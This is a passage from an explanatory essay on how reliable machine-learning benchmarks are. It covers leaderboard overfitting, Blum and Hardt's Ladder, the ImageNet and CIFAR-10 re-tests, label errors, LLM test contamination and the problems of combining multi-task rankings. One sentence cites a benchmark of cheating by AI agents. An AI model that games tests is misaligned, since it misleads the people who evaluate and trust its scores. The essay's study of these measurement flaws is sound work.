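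The team did the same with SuperGLUE, using scores for about 55 models. The 70 ways to choose four of its eight tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different orderings of the top three. Six winners is few among so many models, though, and many of the models were variations on one design, so small chance differences could have decided which came first. The results are a good reason to distrust a narrow lead, but much weaker evidence that a poor method could win by luck.

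GLUE may have systematically favoured transformers. Seven of its tasks involve comparing two pieces of text, which suits transformers because they can relate every word in one text to every word in the other. Dehghani and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that other, equally sensible tasks might have encouraged work on convolutional networks for language.

### What the accuracy column leaves out

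Ranking systems by accuracy alone is also a value judgment, because it gives no credit for any other property. Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky criticised language leaderboards for this in 2020. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that machine learning should value ideas above record scores, cites their work for the complaint that standard evaluations ignore energy use and fairness. Raji and colleagues cite the same work when discussing memory requirements.

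Suppose one system is 90.0% accurate and runs on a phone, and another is 90.5% accurate but needs ten times the memory. An accuracy leaderboard ranks the second one higher, even though a company making a phone app can't use it. Similarly, a team that makes a model five times faster with no loss of accuracy has done something valuable, but it doesn't move up the leaderboard.

Averages can hide unfairness in the same way. A system that is right 96% of the time for nine tenths of its users and 86% for the rest has an overall accuracy of 95%, so it outranks a system that is right 94.5% of the time for everybody. Raji and colleagues point to commercial face recognition products, where good overall figures concealed much worse performance for some groups of people.

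The same accuracy can be good enough for one task and too low for another. Raji and colleagues quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% might be enough for classifying irises, while someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%. Averaging the two scores counts a point gained on either task as equally useful.

The obvious remedy is to report several measures per benchmark, and Niels has already added support for this to the new Papers with Code. A table with accuracy, speed and memory often has no overall winner, which gives a truer picture of the models but weakens the competition. Somebody still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed, and that depends on what the model is used for.

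### Can a finite test stand for general ability?

More fundamentally, Raji and colleagues object to treating ImageNet and GLUE as tests of vision or language understanding in general. They take their title from a 1974 children's book in which Grover, a character from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. He opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Benchmarks leave things out too, because any dataset is finite and somebody chose its contents for a particular purpose or because they were easy to get. About 45% of ImageNet's photographs, for instance, came from the United States, and only around 1% each from China and India.

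An opinion poll of a thousand people can reliably estimate the views of millions because the pollster draws the sample from a known population, so a benchmark's finite size can't be the whole problem. The stronger part of the argument is that nobody has a list of everything people do with language, so nobody can draw a fair sample of "language understanding". The GLUE team selected nine tasks that colleagues found interesting and that had usable data, and no formula for sampling error can measure how well those tasks represent the rest.

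Raji and colleagues think benchmarks work well for concrete tasks, such as transcribing speech, where people can check whether the test resembles the job. For broader claims, they recommend other methods, including sets of questions that each test one skill, close study of a system's errors, and ablation (removing one component to see what it contributed).

The case against sweeping claims about benchmarks is convincing, but it is weaker against using the same benchmarks to compare methods. ImageNet never represented the whole visual world, yet object detection researchers still found ResNet through its leaderboard.

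### The case for shared contests

The best defence of leaderboards is a comparison with what came before them. Koch and Peterson describe early AI as a set of rival schools with no agreed way to settle arguments. Researchers demonstrated their programs on puzzles and simple artificial worlds, but these successes rarely carried over to harder problems. DARPA gave large grants with few conditions, and its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history the agency commissioned, they relied partly on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when researchers presented their results.

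DARPA's first speech recognition contest, in 1987, had two entries. Carnegie Mellon University's system used rules written by experts, while the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly, and the statistical approach won clearly the next year, when five more teams took part. The scoring was crude and ignored grammar and meaning, but within two years the results had done more to settle the dispute than decades of argument.

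ImageNet later did much the same for neural networks. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson suggests that without such benchmarks the field might still not have accepted them. Both episodes suggest that leaderboards are not always conservative. Leaderboards make small improvements to the current favourite the safest choice, but they also let an unpopular method win even if other researchers think poorly of it. The method must first become good at the chosen task, though, and someone has to fund it until it does.

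### Evidence that would settle the argument

Critics and defenders agree on most of the history but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Dehghani and colleagues, for instance, ask how much progress the same effort would have brought with a different class of models.

Researchers could test whether leaderboards have held back good ideas by giving neglected methods the computing power and years of tuning that the favourites have had. If some of them catch up, or match the favourites with much less data, then the leaderboards did hold back good ideas. If they still lag far behind, narrowing the range of methods did little harm. Such a test would be expensive, and few researchers could build a career on it under current publication rules.

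A cheaper study would compare similar research problems that got a benchmark at different times. If benchmarks speed up progress, problems that got one earlier should have improved sooner on a measure nobody was competing on, such as the errors users meet in practice. The main difficulty is that people tend to build benchmarks for problems that already look solvable, which might have improved quickly anyway.

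Language research was less concentrated on a few datasets than computer vision research, and its concentration grew more slowly, if at all. Yet language researchers converged on pretrained transformers as firmly as vision researchers had on convolutional networks. This suggests that spreading research over more datasets wouldn't by itself have kept more methods in use, though the language datasets may have been too similar for this comparison to be strong evidence.

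## Do leaderboard gains reflect real progress?

Thousands of papers report accuracy on the same 50,000 photographs, the validation images from the 2012 ImageNet competition. Most researchers use them as a test set because the labels are public. When a change to a network raises the score, its developers keep the change and other teams build on it. After years of this, networks could score higher on those photographs without being better at recognising objects in general. This is called adaptive overfitting, and until 2019 the conventional view was that popular benchmarks must suffer from it.

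Studies have found surprisingly little overfitting to reused test sets in image classification. Accuracy often falls sharply on new photographs, but the systems that did best on the old ones usually still do best.

### How wrong could the scores be?

A model's true accuracy is the accuracy it would have on an endless supply of images from the same source as the test set. Suppose researchers fix *k* models in advance and then score them all on the same *n* images. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound on the chance that any of the scores is wrong by more than ε:

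$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than }\varepsilon)\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

At 95% confidence the right-hand side is 0.05, which gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 test images, the worst error in measured accuracy is at most 0.6 percentage points for one model, 1.0 across 1,000 models and 1.3 across a million. If every team had designed its network without looking at the test set, reusing the set thousands of times would do almost no harm.

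The bound no longer holds once developers choose each model after seeing earlier scores, because the models then depend on the test images. For $k$ models and $n$ test images, the general guarantee weakens to an error on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 1,000 models, that is about 14 percentage points, more than the gap between a VGG network and the best ImageNet network of 2018.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that produces errors of this kind. In a contest with yes-or-no labels, a competitor submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote of them for each item. Each of these lists matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 submissions against 4,000 labels would give a competitor who knows nothing about the task a score of about 61%. Against 50,000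 labels the score would be about 53%, which is 3 points above chance and well below the rough ceiling of 14 points.

ImageNet's 1,000 categories also make such attacks harder, since theoretical work cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) shows that overfitting a reused test set takes more effort when there are many classes. But analysts can also overfit without intending to. In an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a simulated analyst used held-out data to check which variables were related to the label, built a classifier from them, and scored it on the same held-out data. The score was too high, although many analysts would consider each step normal.

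### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard algorithm, the Ladder, that reveals much less about the hidden labels. It compares each submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old best score, and the competitor learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement. With a margin of one point, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are.

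The guarantee covers the gap between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far. With a suitable margin, the gap is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

For 50,000 images, ignoring constants, that bound is about 7 points after 1,000 submissions and 8 after a million. The $\sqrt{k/n}$ bound passes 100 points long before a million submissions, after which it guarantees nothing. Seven points is still a loose guarantee, but it covers the worst case. When Blum and Hardt attacked the Ladder with a version of their majority vote, the error was no larger than expected from the luckiest random submission.

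"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" replays 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photo contest on a leaderboard designed to limit overfitting to the test data. The leaderboard sets its own margin, showing a new score only if the improvement over the previous best exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two submissions. The ranking barely changed, so in this case the protection did competitors very little harm.

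The Ladder works less well if one competitor has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a competitor had 30 accounts, as Baidu's team did on ImageNet, the test set would need to be about 30 times as large.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. If they use a test set only to check whether a new system clearly beats the previous best, they learn little about the individual test images.

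### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to look for adaptive overfitting. CIFAR-10, from 2009, has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Training on it takes little computing power, so researchers had probably tuned even more systems to it than to ImageNet.

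The team followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from TinyImages, the source of the original images, and matched the original mix of search keywords. Two team members, both graduate students, did the sorting that paid students had done in 2009.

For ImageNet, the team collected photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that fitted a category. Some of the pictures were original validation images, so the team could compare how often workers selected old and new ones. The team then chose ten new images for each category, 10,000 in all, with a spread of selection rates similar to that of the original images. They checked the new images by hand and removed any wrong labels they found.

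They then tested existing networks on the new images. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
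| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new ImageNet accuracy well:

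$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

The slope of 1.11 is the best evidence against adaptive overfitting. Later networks were developed after many more rounds of tuning on the same images. If that tuning had inflated their scores, each point gained on the old images should have come with less than a point on the new ones, but it came with about 1.11 points. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, though good models scored so close to the maximum on the old test that it probably understated the differences between them.

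### Why did accuracy fall?

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

- **Adaptivity gap:** the original score is higher than the model's true accuracy on the original source of images.
- **Distribution gap:** the new images come from a slightly different source, which is harder for the model.
- **Sampling error:** the new test set happens to contain unusually hard images.

With 10,000 images, chance can explain a drop in accuracy of only about one point. Adaptive overfitting could have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, but there is no good reason to expect AlexNet to have overfitted as much as networks that came years later. The distribution gap is therefore the most likely cause.

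The team built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs to test how much accuracy depended on the choice of images. Compared with its accuracy on the original images, the average model was 11.8 points less accurate on the set whose selection rates matched the originals, 3.2 points less accurate on images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points more accurate on the images that workers selected most often. As far as the team could tell, all three sets had correct labels. The 14-point difference between the hardest and easiest sets was as large as the whole range of accuracy among the convolutional networks after AlexNet.

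The matching itself may have caused much of the drop. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) cites later work that traced it to a statistical bias. Only about ten workers judged each new image, so its measured selection rate is partly luck. If 70% of them selected an image from a pool full of poor matches, a larger group would probably have selected it at a lower rate. Matching new images to old ones on measured rates therefore produces a new set that is harder than those rates suggest.

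If this is right, Recht and colleagues didn't reproduce ImageNet's difficulty as closely as they intended. But under both explanations, the drop comes from the new images, so neither supports the idea that years of tuning had made the old scores meaningless.

ImageNet's images may be unusually easy. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by selecting web images based only on their captions. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the recreated dataset. ImageNet's workers had looked at each image before accepting it, and people who select images this way tend to keep typical, simple views of an object.

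### Kaggle's private test sets

To rule out adaptive overfitting that affects all models equally, researchers need a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first. Kaggle's private test sets meet this condition.

In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in about a hundred competitions and, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that the public ranking was a remarkably good guide to the private one, which "deeply surprised" its authors.

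The Kaggle evidence is in some ways better than the new ImageNet test, because the distribution gap should be close to zero and the data are more varied. However, Kaggle limits how often teams can submit, and a typical competition lasts months, while researchers have used ImageNet's validation images for over a decade.

Similarity between models may also limit overfitting to the test set. Recht and colleagues observed that convolutional networks made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10. If 1,000 networks mostly get the same images wrong, the best score among them owes much less to luck than the best score among 1,000 unrelated systems. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) examines this explanation, which doesn't depend on researchers having been careful with the test set.

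### ImageNot

Trained networks ranked in the same order on the new test sets, but those sets contained similar photographs, so the designs themselves could still have been tailored to ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this in *ImageNot* with a dataset that matches ImageNet's size and number of categories but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained well-known designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and the improvements over earlier designs were similar in size.

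Freiesleben and Zezulka count six designs in the comparison. Six models can be ranked in 720 orders, so a perfect match is very unlikely to be luck. But these were landmark designs, each a large improvement on earlier ones, and large gaps are easier to reproduce than small ones. The experiment is good evidence that the main gains on ImageNet were real progress in learning from large collections of web images, but much weaker evidence about which of two networks is better when their scores are half a point apart.

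### Errors in ImageNet's labels

A new network can also raise its score by learning patterns in ImageNet's label errors. The organisers' check had found only 0.3% of labels wrong. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a ResNet-50 to flag 5,440 validation images with doubtful labels and asked five workers about each one. The workers rejected the label, or couldn't agree on it, for 2,916 images (5.8% of the validation set). The same method found errors in 0.5% of CIFAR-10's test images.

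Northcutt and colleagues then had experts review a sample that included images the software hadn't flagged. The results suggest that closer to 20% of ImageNet's validation images have a label problem. In about half of those, the original label is correct, but so is another.

Correcting or removing the labelling errors left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, however, switching from the original to the corrected labels nearly reversed the order. NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that larger networks had learned to imitate the labelling mistakes, so a smaller network could be the better choice where mislabelled data are common.

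The reversal probably overstates the problem. A ResNet-50 had picked out the doubtful images and suggested the corrections, which favors networks that make similar predictions, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. Also, a network that predicts the wrong label for an image can't also predict the corrected one, so some reversal was almost inevitable.

Beyer and colleagues collected suggested labels from several models and asked people which ones applied to each image, so an image could have several correct answers. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models they tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

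Some of the missing gain came from models guessing which of several correct labels ImageNet had used. A picture of a desktop computer, for example, usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. Choosing at random among the correct labels would match the ImageNet label for this category about 30% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best models, matched it 71% of the time, presumably because it had learned labeling patterns from the training set, which was labeled by the same process.

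Recht and colleagues couldn't have detected whether networks had learned the quirks of ImageNet's labels, because they copied its labelling process and such networks would have benefited on the new images too. Their slope of 1.11 is therefore compatible with the slope of 0.51 that Beyer and colleagues found. Late gains on ImageNet carried over to new images labelled in the same way, but perhaps half of each gain disappeared when people judged the answers more fairly.

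Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published a much more thorough audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, in August 2026. They trained seven annotators and had them relabel the whole validation set with help from AI models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images had more than one correct label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet category.

The new labels changed some rankings. EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet's own labels, led SigLIP2-g, trained on web images and their captions, by 87.1% to 86.7% on the original labels, but SigLIP2-g led by 89.0% to 88.2% on the new ones. General-purpose models gained most. GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, the top model on both sets of labels, stayed at about 91%. The original labels seem to favour models trained on similar labels, although here the advantage was too small to hide large differences in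 accuracy.

Volkov and colleagues also estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 images in the new 2019 ImageNet test set are mislabeled, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy. The estimate assumes that their models would make mistakes equally often on both test sets if the labels were equally good, which won't be true if the new images are harder.

### Where ImageNet gains stopped helping

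Networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on other standard image datasets. But Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found that all 12 datasets in an influential study of this question came from the web, as ImageNet did. They chose six datasets that experts had collected for practical purposes, and on each one they fine-tuned 19 pretrained networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%.

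Including the weakest networks, such as AlexNet, better ImageNet scores went with better results on the practical tasks. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, the relationship nearly vanished:

| Dataset | Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per extra ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Identify proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Name the animal in a wildlife photograph | 0.17 | 0.11 |
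| SIIM-ISIC | Detect melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava | Diagnose leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| APTOS | Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

For EuroSAT, the likely reason is that the task was already easy, since nearly all the networks were at least 98.5% accurate. The other tasks had room for improvement. Changes to the data and training helped, but newer or deeper networks mostly didn't. The winning entry for cassava leaves combined several networks and reached 91.3%, while individual networks of very different designs got about 89%. On the eye scans, where the maximum score is 1, the best Kaggle entry scored 0.936. With larger images, more training data and more varied image distortions, a ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the much deeper ResNet-152 only 0.890.

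Some of the flat results could hide small gains. Fang and colleagues tested on only 732 eye scans, too few to detect a half-point improvement. But the data do rule out that each new ImageNet point brought close to a full point on these tasks.

Fang and colleagues suggest that newer networks are better mainly at learning from web images. They repeated the earlier study's CIFAR-10 test with their own methods and again found a strong relationship between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 accuracy, so differences in training don't explain why the two studies' findings differ. But similarity to ImageNet doesn't fully explain the findings, because ImageNet gains helped more with microscope images of proteins than with ordinary photographs of leaves.

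These findings don't contradict the ImageNot results, because ImageNot, like ImageNet, consists of web images and has far more training data than any of the six practical datasets. But they limit what a hospital or a farmer can infer from a model's high rank on ImageNet.

### Rankings instead of scores

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the papers on the Ladder, ImageNot and LAION, argues that benchmarks are useful for ranking models but that the scores themselves mean much less. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, his group treats reliable rankings as what a theory of benchmarks has to explain. Salaudeen and Hardt contrast the stable ranking of models on ImageNot with accuracy, which typically drops sharply after even small changes to a dataset.

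A simple model from Recht and colleagues shows how the order can survive when the scores don't. Give each network a skill *s*, and suppose that the difficulty of the test images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Harder images lower every network's accuracy, but a more skilled network always stays ahead. With σ = 1, raising μ by half a unit takes a network from 82.9% to 72.5% and another from 56.5% to 42.5%. The real figures for PNASNet and AlexNet on the new ImageNet images were 72.2% and 44.0%.

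The model uses a single number to describe how good a network is. This is a reasonable approximation for networks trained on the same million photographs with the same labels, as nearly all the networks in these studies were, but it works less well for systems trained on different data. Volkov and colleagues found that EfficientNetV2's accuracy on drawings, toys and other imitations of real objects was 9.8 points below its average, while GPT-5.4's was 2.3 points below. A test with more drawings would therefore help GPT-5.4 relative to EfficientNetV2. *LOVM* (2023) likewise found that ranking vision-language models by ImageNet accuracy missed changes in their order from one dataset to another.

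Close rankings are unreliable even among similar systems. When Blum and Hardt compared the top ten entries in their Kaggle contest on fresh data, only those in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader. The size of a lead may also change on new data even when the order holds, as the signs of over-tuning to COCO showed.

The ranking can also depend on the measure. For melanoma, Fang and colleagues found that the networks stayed closer to their ImageNet order when scored by accuracy than when scored by the competition's own measure, which is based on how well a system ranks malignant images above harmless ones. Only about 9% of the images were malignant, so a system could be about 91% accurate without detecting any melanomas.

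Most of the evidence for stable rankings comes from image classifiers trained on similar data. Language models learn from very different collections of text, and their rankings have been much less stable.

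## What changed when one model could attempt every test?

Teams in the ImageNet competition mostly trained on the same 1.28 million photographs, so a higher score usually meant a better method. Developers of large language models instead train them on much of the public web and rarely publish the data, so outsiders can't know which test questions a model has already seen. The same model can also attempt almost any test that can be written as text, so researchers have to combine dozens of scores to say which model is better overall.

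In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt blames these two changes for ending the stable rankings of the ImageNet period. The evidence mostly supports him, although the strongest models did well on at least one test they couldn't have seen in advance.

### MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which replaced GLUE and SuperGLUE as the standard language benchmark, doesn't require fine-tuning. It has 14,042 four-choice exam questions on subjects from law to virology. Researchers usually show a model five sample questions with answers before asking the real one. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 43.9% right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

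Students had collected the questions from free sources online, and many are faulty. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample in 2024 and estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key or wording too unclear to answer. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. A model that scores 90% gets about 1,400 questions wrong, and if the estimate is right, faulty questions could account for up to 900 of them.

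Developers of the leading models have stopped reporting MMLU scores. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found none in the public reports for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max. The most likely reason is saturation, since several earlier models had already passed 90%. Agarwal and Jain add that a developer may also leave out a benchmark because of cost or because the result is unflattering. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, has a reported MMLU score of 90.6%, which makes it look close to the frontier. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, its reported score is 81.7%, compared with 91.6% for Claude Opus 5.

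### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Sometimes a web page reproduces the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for cheating by AI agents, reviews two kinds that are harder to catch: paraphrased questions, which a search for matching text misses, and new datasets built from the old benchmark. Many developers delete training text that overlaps too much with known tests, but outsiders can rarely check how well this worked.

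Researchers can, however, write a new test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 collection of about 8,500 school maths problems. The team, at the data company Scale AI, showed human writers three GSM8K problems at a time and asked for new ones of similar difficulty. A second person then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed this and later checks and became GSM1k, which the team kept private.

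The new GSM1k problems seem to have closely matched those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 1,205 problems is about 1.2 points, so chance can't explain the largest drops. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test.

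The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, scored about the same on both tests. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model. Even the overfitted models could do some real arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new test but still solved more than half of the problems.

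When researchers remade ImageNet's test set, every network lost accuracy, but the ranking hardly changed. On the new problems in GSM1k, only some model families lost accuracy, so contamination could change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues also tested several little-known models from near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and many did substantially worse on GSM1k.

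The good result for the leading models may not extend to harder tests. A model that can already solve nearly every problem gains almost nothing from memorising the answers, so an easy test can't reveal much about contamination in the best models.

### Practice on the format

A model can also gain an advantage without seeing any test questions. If its training data contain many multiple-choice questions, it will be better at choosing among A, B, C and D. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They show that it can badly distort comparisons, though they don't consider it cheating.

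They tested 56 base models, which developers have pretrained but not yet tuned to follow instructions, and separated those trained before November 2023 from newer ones. Around that date, developers began to report adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing the data by its effect on benchmark scores. To compare models trained with equal computing power, the team fitted this equation to the accuracy *A*:

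$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

*C* is the computing power used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point on the log scale where models begin to beat guessing, and *r* is the accuracy from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems to prepare for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose lead fell to about half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

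The best evidence that format was responsible comes from ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Researchers normally don't show the model a list of options on these tests. Instead, they check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead when scored this way. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. When the team removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead on that test nearly vanished.

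These results are convincing for MMLU but harder to interpret for GSM8K, because a model trained on 600,000 maths problems learns maths as well as the test's format. If a newer model had learned more maths in pretraining, training the older ones on these problems could hide a real advantage. The comparison also holds computing power fixed, so it leaves out the gains models made by using more of it. Smaller models improved too. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar computing power to train but takes far more to run.

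Practice also changes when an ability seems to appear. On MMLU, models scored near chance until their pretraining used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. Models that had practiced on 64,000 examples began to beat chance at about $6\times10^{20}$ operations, so part of what looked like a sudden new ability was familiarity with the test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before comparing them. They liken this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude did better. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became normal. The proposal is a sensible way to compare downloadable models, but it is much less useful for closed ones because outsiders usually can't fine-tune them freely.

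### Benchmarks as training environments

Training on the test task has become easier with agents, models that carry out multi-step work on a computer. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The task, the workspace and the checking program make up a training environment. An agent benchmark has the same three parts, so a developer can train directly on its tasks or write thousands of similar ones.

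*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks for overlap with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K and Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The check covered identical passages, near-duplicates and similarity in meaning.

A careful check of this kind can find copied or paraphrased tasks, but it can't remove the advantage of having practised similar work. Many developers wouldn't want it to, since people need agents that can use a command line. Still, two agents with equal scores may differ a lot on an unfamiliar job if one has practised thousands of tasks like the test and the other hasn't.

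### When tests vote

A buyer who wants the best model overall has to combine results from many tests that rank the models differently. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat this as an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, as GLUE did. Others use only each task's ranking, which avoids comparing a point of maths accuracy with a point on a translation test.

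Using only rankings causes a different problem. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two. Someone then adds a weaker model, C, which finishes last on the first three tasks but beats A on the other two.

| | A, before | B, before | A, with C | B, with C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on tasks 1 to 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank on tasks 4 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average rank | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

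Adding C moves B ahead of A in average rank, although neither model has changed and A still beats B on three of the five tasks. If there had been only three tasks and A had won two of them, adding C could have produced a tie between A and B but not a reversal.

A better formula can't fully solve this. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates, no voting rule based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. For benchmarks, the conditions are that a model that beats another on every task must rank above it, that no single task may decide the whole ranking, and that the order of two models must depend only on how the tasks rank those two. Benchmarks that average ranks, or count how often each model beats the others, break the last condition.

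Averaging scores avoids Arrow's theorem, but the resulting ranking still depends on how widely each task's scores are spread. Replacing half of a task's labels with random ones shrinks the gaps between models on that task by about half without changing their expected order. In an average, this has the same effect as halving the task's weight.

Zhang and Hardt searched for the noise levels that would change each benchmark's overall ranking the most. They also measured how much its tasks disagreed, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for unrelated ones. GLUE's tasks mostly agreed (0.16), and the worst noise reversed the order of 11% of model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard's tasks disagreed much more (0.82), and the worst noise reversed 54% of pairs. Across seven benchmarks that average scores, those whose tasks disagreed more were consistently less stable. Eleven benchmarks that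 combine rankings showed the same pattern, but more weakly, when Zhang and Hardt added lower-ranked models.

These are worst cases, and for some tasks the search could randomise up to 99% of the labels. When the team kept at least half of the labels intact, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. The trade-off is still hard to avoid. If models rank the same on every task, the overall ranking is stable, but the extra tasks add little to a single test. If the rankings differ, the overall winner depends on how much weight each task gets.

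### Epoch's Capabilities Index

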